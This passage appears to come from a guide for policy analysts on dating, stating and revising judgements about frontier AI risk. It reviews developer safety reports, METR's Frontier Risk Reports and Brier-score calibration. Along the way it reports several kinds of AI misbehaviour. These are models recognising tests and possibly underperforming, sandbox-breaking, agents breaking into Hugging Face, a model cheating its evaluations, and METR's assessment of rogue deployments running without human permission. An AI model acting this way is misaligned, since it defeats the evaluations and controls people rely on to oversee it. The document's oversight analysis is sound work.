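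In that *Risk Report*, Anthropic comes closer to the language of intelligence analysts. It judges that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models covered, and supports this with four narrower claims, each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One explicitly relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Several weak reasons can support a strong conclusion only if they are at least partly independent, and a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could distort both the earlier assessments and the current one. Anthropic lists unnoticed awareness of evaluations among the limitations.

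The phrase "very unlikely" could also confuse an official. In ICD 203, it means a chance of 5% to 20%, which would be alarming for severe misalignment. Anthropic is not bound by that scale and may well mean a much smaller chance, which it could make clear by putting a number beside the phrase.

Anthropic replaced its top model within seven weeks of publishing the Opus 5.5 card in September. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which models looked for 1,829 previously published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.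 An author writing in December can cite the Opus 5.5 card for what that model did, but needs newer evidence to claim that Anthropic's models cannot do something.

### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's safety material for Gemini 4 Argon is much longer than its rivals' summaries. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach on October 13. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) compares the model with Google's thresholds, called critical capability levels. It gives separate conclusions for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and covers elicitation and independent testing. In the weapons chapter, Google also considers whether Argon recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

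In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz reports that Google's summary of its frontier assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds", the same kind of wording that OpenAI uses. In both cases, readers should treat the wording as a decision about precautions, not as an estimate of what the model can do.

He welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also found that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently so that Argon always won. This matters for dating evidence because using an older or weaker comparison model changes how much progress a result seems to show. A report is easier to trust if it uses the same comparison models throughout.

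On AI research, Google's first finding is "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Its second is that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. The first finding sounds absolute, but its meaning depends on how readers interpret "significant" and "end-to-end". Anthropic's test of a sustained doubling is easier to check. Google does, however, set out the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment in a separate section, much as Barnett and Thiergart recommended.

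*Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (The Culled Criterion, 2026) reports that Google soon followed Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for cyber defence unveiled in late October. It also reports that Google ran the published tests with guardrails off and gave only trusted defenders access. If so, Carbon's scores are weak evidence of what an ordinary user could get from it. The article comes from an AI-assisted news page, so an author should use it only to find Google's own documents.

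### Two assessments from public bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 summarises research from before December 2025, so every model discussed so far in this section is too new to be included. The report states this cut-off in its introduction, so a careful reader can take claims about "current systems" as claims about systems tested by late 2025.

The report describes disagreement among experts instead of combining their views into one estimate. On loss of control, for example, it presents experts as divided over how likely it is. This gives readers what Friedman and Zeckhauser call the range of reasonable opinion, but not how many experts hold each view or whether they disagree about today's models or future ones. An official could use the same paragraph to support either acting now or waiting.

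The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the terms of the UK's Probability Yardstick in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). It judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or did not change. Putting the assumption in the same sentence as the likelihood is worth copying, because the judgement no longer applies if defences improve quickly.

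The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. On its probability yardstick, "unlikely" means roughly a 25% to 35% chance, so such an attack before then would not prove the NCSC wrong.

The assessment dates from May 2025 and concerns attackers in general, not any named model, so there is no model snapshot to record and readers cannot trace each judgement to a test. It came out about six months before Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign and about eleven months before a model first completed AISI's 32-step attack. The December author can cite it as a clearly worded forecast from 2025, but should not use it to support a claim about what AI can do at the end of 2026.

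### Stein-Perlman's charge

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety claims, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* in 2025. His main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explain why their results indicated safety, even though their models often scored highly. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on most of the biological tests in its report. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain why they had not yet reached that point or what score would have shown that they had.

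Stein-Perlman made similar complaints about Google and Anthropic. Google reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model's scores to people's. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, the comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe.

Stein-Perlman's second complaint was poor elicitation. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods and raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated a result to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they were bad, since companies publish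 too little for a systematic check. The examples therefore show that large errors happen, but not how often.

One reader replied that very high thresholds might be necessary because tests at the time did not require long-term memory or continuous learning, which made models look more useful than they would be in practice. This is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, but the developer's report needs to include it. The same reader agreed that Anthropic should be more open about its reasoning.

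Parts of the criticism no longer apply to the 2026 reports. OpenAI now gives a threshold for each biological test, the human scores behind most of those thresholds, and the model's scores with and without refusals. It also names a kind of evidence that could change its judgment about the High rating. The central claim about Astra's cyber ability is that the model has the dangerous capability, and successful attacks can support that claim directly. Reassurance now has to come from the safeguards, and the evidence that they work needs a separate review.

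Anthropic's reasoning has improved too. It compared Opus 5.5 with a model that had already been found to be below CB-2. When it compared Sonnet 4 with Opus 4, Opus 4 had not been cleared in that way. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 also refers to particular weaknesses, so a critic can ask whether each one still exists. Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz agreed with the outcome for Opus 4.6 but thought that the process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

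The criticism applies best to the remaining negative conclusions. OpenAI does not explain what it would conclude if Astra passed one of the four Critical biology tests and failed the other three. Anthropic does not say in its summary how many of the disqualifying weaknesses a model could overcome and still fall below CB-2. In October 2026, Mowshowitz found Google's scores hard to interpret, which is nearly the same complaint that Stein-Perlman made about Google in 2025, even though the newer report is far longer.

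Stein-Perlman also wanted a way to hold companies accountable for how they run and interpret their tests. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilot may improve the evidence on safeguards more than it improves conclusions about dangerous capabilities.

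### Why developers write this way

Some assessments leave out details to protect the public. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into and the details of the attacks because many systems might still be unpatched. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private, although it showed them to selected outside reviewers. An assessor can accept such omissions more easily when the developer says what kind of information is missing and who has seen it.

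Ruling a capability out is also slow and expensive. Even Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial was too small to determine how much the models it tested helped novices. A developer that waited for a study like that would have to either delay every release or leave the model without safeguards in the meantime. By stating that it "cannot rule out" a capability, the developer can add safeguards while it continues testing. OpenAI used that phrase for Astra and reported a positive finding 25 days later.

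Acting early inconveniences legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people defending their own systems. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

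Developers may leave out probabilities because they prefer phrases that later evidence cannot contradict. Neither secrecy nor cost explains the omission, since on August 7 OpenAI could have added its best estimate of the chance that Astra was Critical, as a single rounded figure, without helping any attacker. "We cannot rule it out" remains true of August whatever Astra turned out to be able to do, whereas a figure such as "a 60% chance" would let outsiders score the company's forecasting record.

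The author writing in December can still use these documents by quoting the developer's phrase with its date and then estimating the likelihood separately. The table lists the starting point each assessment provides.

| Assessment | Snapshot and date | Source | Likelihood | Confidence | Reach beyond the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Astra, cyber | Astra; card of September 3, 2026 | Developer, with tests by Irregular | None; "meets" Critical | "We believe" | None claimed; GPT-6 Cyber followed in November |
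| OpenAI on Astra, biology | Astra and a version trained not to refuse; same card | Developer, with tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | None; "precautionarily" High, not Critical | No level; laboratory studies could change the High verdict | None claimed |
| Anthropic on Opus 5.5, novel weapons | Opus 5.5; card of September 22, 2026 | Developer | None; treated as below CB-2 | No level in the summary | Relies partly on the judgement about Mythos 5.1 |
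| Google on Argon | Argon; report of October 2026 | Developer, with independent testing | "Cannot rule out" some thresholds | Key assumptions listed for loss of control | Carbon followed in late October |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Many models; evidence from before December 2025 | International experts summarising published research | Mostly in words | Describes disagreement among experts | Wide; refers to "current systems" |
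| NCSC on AI and cyber threats | No named model; May 2025 | Government body | Yardstick terms | No separate rating for each judgement | Wide; forecasts to 2027 |

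## Revising the judgement and checking its calibration

New models could make the December report out of date within weeks, as happened with the Opus 5.5 card. The author can prepare by giving each judgement a review date and listing the events that would bring that date forward.

### Review dates and triggers

How soon a judgement needs review depends on what it claims. "Model A failed thirty times in March" needs no review date, because no later model can change it, but "No current model can do X" may need one within weeks. For claims about current models, the usual gap between major releases is a sensible upper limit, since a longer wait leaves the claim unchecked through at least one new generation. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about two and a half doublings in a year.

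The office should also name the person who will do the review. If nobody has done it by the date at the end of Iacono's model-currency statement, the office should mark the judgement as unreviewed.

| Trigger | Judgements at risk | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Claims that current models cannot do X | Mark the claim as untested on the new model and arrange a bridge test |
| New tools or a larger computing budget | The same claims, and any estimated success rate | Compare the new settings with the recorded test conditions |
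| A failed bridge test, meaning one that contradicts the old conclusion | The conclusion itself | Withdraw or rewrite it at once |
| An incident | Claims about safeguards and about how models behave outside tests | Find out which model and which safeguards were involved |

New models appear too often for an author to rewrite the report for each one. Marking a claim as untested on the new model takes a minute, and the label stays accurate until someone runs the test.

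Incidents are harder to use because the people involved were not keeping records for an assessor. After OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the facts METR wants, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. An assessor needs nearly the same facts to decide which judgements the incident affects.

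### Keeping the old text visible

In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. The original version covered the section as METR first received it, and the second accounted for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the original to readers and added an appendix to each version explaining the differences.

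Anthropic had judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models to be very low. METR's review found the evidence for this inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. An assessor who recorded only that the conclusion was unchanged would hide the change in the reasons for it.

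A revision note should therefore explain whether the models changed, new evidence appeared, or the author made a mistake. For example, in February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time classifiers, which block dangerous requests, among its protections. It later discovered that these classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that it involved about 50,000 contractors, and that Anthropic raised its rating to low but not negligible because other such undiscovered problems now seemed more likely.

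At least part of the increase in the rating between February and August came from a fault that already existed in February. A reader who compared only the two ratings might miss this and conclude that the models had become more dangerous. The right revision would leave the February rating in place and add a dated note that one of the protections it relied on had a serious fault.

The December author can keep a log like this one for the invented case:

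| Version | Date | Judgement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 December 2026 | 40% chance that Model B would succeed at least once in 30 runs | First version; nobody had tested Model B |
| 2.0 | 10 December 2026 | At least one current model can do X | New evidence; Model B succeeded in 2 of 10 runs |

The first row stays in the log after the second replaces it, so that people can later check how good the author's estimate was.

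### How often others have to update

The EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic's policy and the *International AI Safety Report* use different schedules.

| | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's Risk Reports | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | The whole company, including models it uses only internally | Published research on general-purpose AI |
| Regular schedule | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Every three to six months | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025 |
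| Force | Voluntary to sign, but signatories commit to the rules | Company policy | No duty on developers |

The Code is the strictest of the three because it combines a schedule with triggers. Signatories must describe in advance the conditions that would invalidate their case for a model's safety. Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. The six-month limit alone would be far too slow, since OpenAI went from Astra to the GPT-6.2 models in under three months.

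Anthropic's schedule is easier to change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts the periodic reports among the policy's most important "soft 'commitments'", but notes that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time. So far the company has narrowly kept to its schedule, with reports in February and August.

The August report came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that this cut-off fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that such a gap between cut-off and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Anthropic at least gives the cut-off date, so readers know to look elsewhere for Opus 5.

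Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models (2025) shows how to handle the weeks between finishing a draft and publishing it. The report reviewed the state of risk as of early summer 2025, using evidence mostly from before 20 August. When reviewers commented, the company edited the text to clarify the situation at that time and did not add newer safeguards, so the report does not mix old capabilities with new protections. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also argued that its assessment applied to future models within a stated scope. Such a scope can work alongside a review date if somebody checks each new model against the scope.

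Even with regular reports, ratings are not always comparable. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, but the February rating was for a category called "sabotage" and the August rating was for "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and CB-2 between the two reports.

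The *International AI Safety Report* has Key Updates because the field changes too quickly for one report a year. Each update covers selected developments, so it may not mention a claim because the claim is outside its subject. The December author should not treat the absence of a correction as confirmation.

### METR's Frontier Risk Reports

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the clearest example of a dated judgement. METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

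The summary begins with the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed, so a reader who went by the publication date would think the evidence was two months newer than it was.

METR wrote its main conclusion in the past tense, judging that agents "at the time of our assessment" could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment and might have tried to, but lacked the ability to make one that would hold up well against security measures. New models cannot make that conclusion false, though better evidence about the same period could show that it was wrong. In a separate sentence, METR said it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. It also tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

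The wording dates the judgement more precisely than it states its likelihood. "Plausibly" could describe a 20% chance or a 70% chance. The forecast gives a direction but no number, and "substantially" and "the coming months" are vague enough that people could disagree about whether it came true. A version that could be scored might give the probability that METR's next report would find agents able to keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

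METR also worded the forecast more firmly when it repeated it. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR wrote that more robust rogue deployments "will become substantially more plausible", where the original report said "we expect". In the same progress report, METR praises the project for bounding the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. An author should quote the original report, which has many caveats about its sources.

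Those caveats appear in a note on METR's arrangements with the companies. Each company gave METR non-public information and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

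METR stands by its conclusions, but most of these omissions would make the companies look better, so a source descriptor should mention them. One reader commented on the summary that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR lists a second exercise, dated August to October 2026. The entry gives no findings, so the December author cannot use it to confirm or revise the spring conclusions. The author can record that the exercise took place and plan a review for when its findings are available.

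METR published two narrower judgements that autumn, both on Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

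In May, METR had agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The November judgement concerns a different model, so it does not correct the May one. Both can be right, given the dates and tenses METR used.

The terms of access also changed from one publication to the next:

| METR publication | What the companies could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, 19 May | Leave silently, or redact their own non-public information | No other redactions mattered to the conclusions, except where noted |
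| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions and no changed conclusions, only minor edits |
| Review of the automated R&D section, 5 November | Redact non-public information | The review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

An author who cites all three should describe METR separately for each. The October review involved the strongest veto and the least information, although the reviewers found nothing redacted.

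### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If an author gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70 of them should turn out true. The outcome of a single claim cannot show whether 70% was right.

The Brier score is a common way to grade a set of forecasts. For each one, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average:

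*Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²*

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose the December author made these five invented forecasts in June 2026:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer will replace Model A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| An open-weight model will match Model A's general score | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
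| A newer model will complete task X | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| A second team will repeat the March test on Model A | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A government will ban Model A | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 1.11, so the Brier score is 0.222, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. More than half of the total comes from the forecast about task X, which was also the most important forecast for the report. The average does not show this, so the author should publish the whole list of forecasts as well as the score.

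A good Brier score requires more than calibration. Suppose 30% of a large set of events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but cannot tell a minister which events to worry about. A second forecaster sorts the events into two equal groups and correctly gives one group 50% and the other 10%. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.17, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, an ability researchers call discrimination.

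### Two track records

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by analysts in Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were too close to 50% given how well they could tell what would happen, especially for harder forecasts and those that mattered more to policy. Adjusting the probabilities to correct for this improved calibration substantially.

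The record for AI is shorter and less encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benchmark results don't show whether models can help someone cause severe harm, but this finding is still a warning to authors who rely on their own sense of what the next model will be able to do.

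The two groups made different mistakes, so a correction that helps one could make the other's forecasts worse. An underconfident analyst should move a 30% forecast further from 50%, perhaps to 15%. An AI author who tends to underestimate progress should instead raise a 30% forecast that a successor will succeed. If that author lowered the forecast to 15% and the successor succeeded, the squared error would be 0.72 instead of 0.49. Assessors therefore need a record of their own forecasts before they adopt a correction based on someone else's.

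### Why capability judgements are hard to score

Building such a record takes a long time because there are few cases. Suppose an author has given ten capability judgements an 80% chance each. A perfectly calibrated author would still see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time. An overconfident author, whose 80% judgements come true only 60% of the time, would see eight or more come true about 17% of the time. Ten results are too few to distinguish the two authors reliably. Capability judgements are also correlated, since one new training method could make several inability claims false in the same month.

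Many judgements never get a clear outcome. Developers define thresholds by what a model would let people do in the real world, and nobody will run the decisive experiment on novel weapons. Whether a model has crossed a less dangerous threshold can also stay in dispute. Nearly four months after the cut-off for Anthropic's August report, METR wrote that it was plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. That did not settle whether they had, so a forecast that they would stay below it could not be scored.

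A numerical test does not always settle whether a forecast was right. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article in Transformer, compares this to a scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. A forecast that the model would exceed 24 hours would have been wrong under METR's standard rule and right under the most generous one, so forecasters have to specify the scoring rule before the test.

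Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. If an assessment leads a developer to add safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or there may never have been much danger. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they cannot see what would have happened without the safeguards.

Anthropic's contractor platforms seem to provide an unplanned test of this question, since their filters were off for eleven months. Clubic reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

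This is weak evidence that the filters are unnecessary. Contractors were there to rate answers, and most of them probably did not know that the filters were off. An attacker who knew of the gap might have behaved very differently. The result suggests only that nobody exploited this gap in an obvious way.

Assessors can avoid some of these problems by forecasting the result of a planned test instead of a harm. The outcome is quick and clear, and evaluators can switch off safeguards that would otherwise prevent it. The accuracy of these forecasts then measures the assessors' judgement about capability, but not how well they understand the danger to the public.

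### A review date and a forecast for Model B

The author's estimate of 1 December did not match the planned test, though this only became obvious later. It gave a 40% chance that Model B would succeed at least once in 30 runs, but the evaluators had planned only ten. Because Model B succeeded, the forecast could be scored, and its squared error was 0.36. If all ten runs had failed, nobody could have scored it, since one of the other twenty might have succeeded. A forecast that can be scored only when the event happens will distort the author's record, so the next one has to match the test exactly.

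The author sets 31 March 2027 as the review date and arranges for the evaluators to run Model B ten more times in February. The estimates come from the same calculation as before, with a uniform prior and without the March 2026 runs, and the author rounds them to the nearest five percentage points:

> Evaluators will run task X on Model B ten more times between 1 and 28 February 2027, with the same snapshot, prompt, tools and limits as in December. We estimate a 90% chance of at least one success, a 45% chance of at least three and a 15% chance of at least five. The specialist who graded the December runs will grade these too, and will count any run in which the model cheated as a failure. If the evaluators do not complete all ten runs by 28 February, the forecast is void. We will review our judgements about task X on 31 March 2027, or earlier if a developer releases a major new model or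 adds tools, if a bridge test contradicts one of them, or if an incident involves this task.

The three probabilities describe one test, so they count as a single case in the author's record. If Model B succeeds twice, their average squared error will be about 0.08. If it never succeeds, the error will be about 0.35, though the author estimates the chance of that at roughly one in ten.

Ten failures in February would lower the estimated success rate from 25% to 14%. The author would revise the rate but keep "Model B can do X", because the two successes in December would still support it. If the developer withdraws Model B in January, the forecast is void, and the author must review "At least one current model can do X" immediately, because it relied on Model B being available.
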